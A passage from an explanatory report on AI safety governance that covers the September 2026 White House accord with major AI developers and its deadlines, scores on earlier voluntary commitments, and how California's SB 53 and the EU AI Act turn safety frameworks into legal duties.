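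A summit host could copy the design of the White House accord of 29 September 2026, although it was not a summit pledge. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, monitor them, hire outside auditors and have a committee of board members review the results. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

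The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates with the government in early December.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
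| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

None of these steps was due yet in early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept the accord. Most of the steps will be easy to check if the companies disclose them, but the last only requires companies to have an aim. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline.

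Outside audits would fill a gap. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks 0% for the role of internal auditors, and warned that a company could choose an outside auditor without enough expertise or independence. The accord's origins are another reason for caution. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A text that suits one large developer may be easy for similar companies to accept and not demand much of them.

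Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told them that only strong regulation, legal liability and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

Whether a pledge is kept may depend as much on who signs it as on its design. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on earlier promises they made to the Biden administration, in three groups, between July 2023 and July 2024. Scores were clearly related to when a company signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged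 about 41%. The forum's advice may have helped, but its members also include some of the richest developers, which can afford more safety staff.

### From voluntary pledges to law

Lawmakers in California and the EU have turned parts of the Seoul pledge into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

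In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, and developers can use a code of practice as one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety rules must keep a safety and security framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office with each update. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must comply with the Act another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

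A company that ignored the Seoul pledge risked a bad grade from a watchdog, but under either law it may have to answer to a regulator. The laws also cover developers that never signed the pledge, if they are large enough and do business where the laws apply.

The dates suggest that neither law began with the Seoul pledge. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill with a similar duty in February 2024, also before the summit. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener's SB 53 followed in 2025. Anthropic's first framework is older than all of these, so the idea of such frameworks did not come from Seoul either.

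The pledge probably had more influence on the details. It helped spread safety frameworks from a few companies to twelve, which gave lawmakers examples to work from and made it harder for developers to argue that writing them was impractical. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all disclosed enough. This is good evidence that the legislators built on the companies' practice, and it suggests that incomplete follow-through was one of their reasons for passing a law.

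Legal enforcement may also encourage companies to promise less, because vague wording is safer when the state can fine a developer for violating its own framework. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. The separation lets it try stricter promises in the voluntary policy with less legal risk, but regulators may be unable to enforce those promises.

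Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to list every commitment it changes. Zhu recommends requiring this, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without mentioning a promise it has removed. Anthropic does publish a list of changes to its compliance framework, but it has removed the framework's three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.
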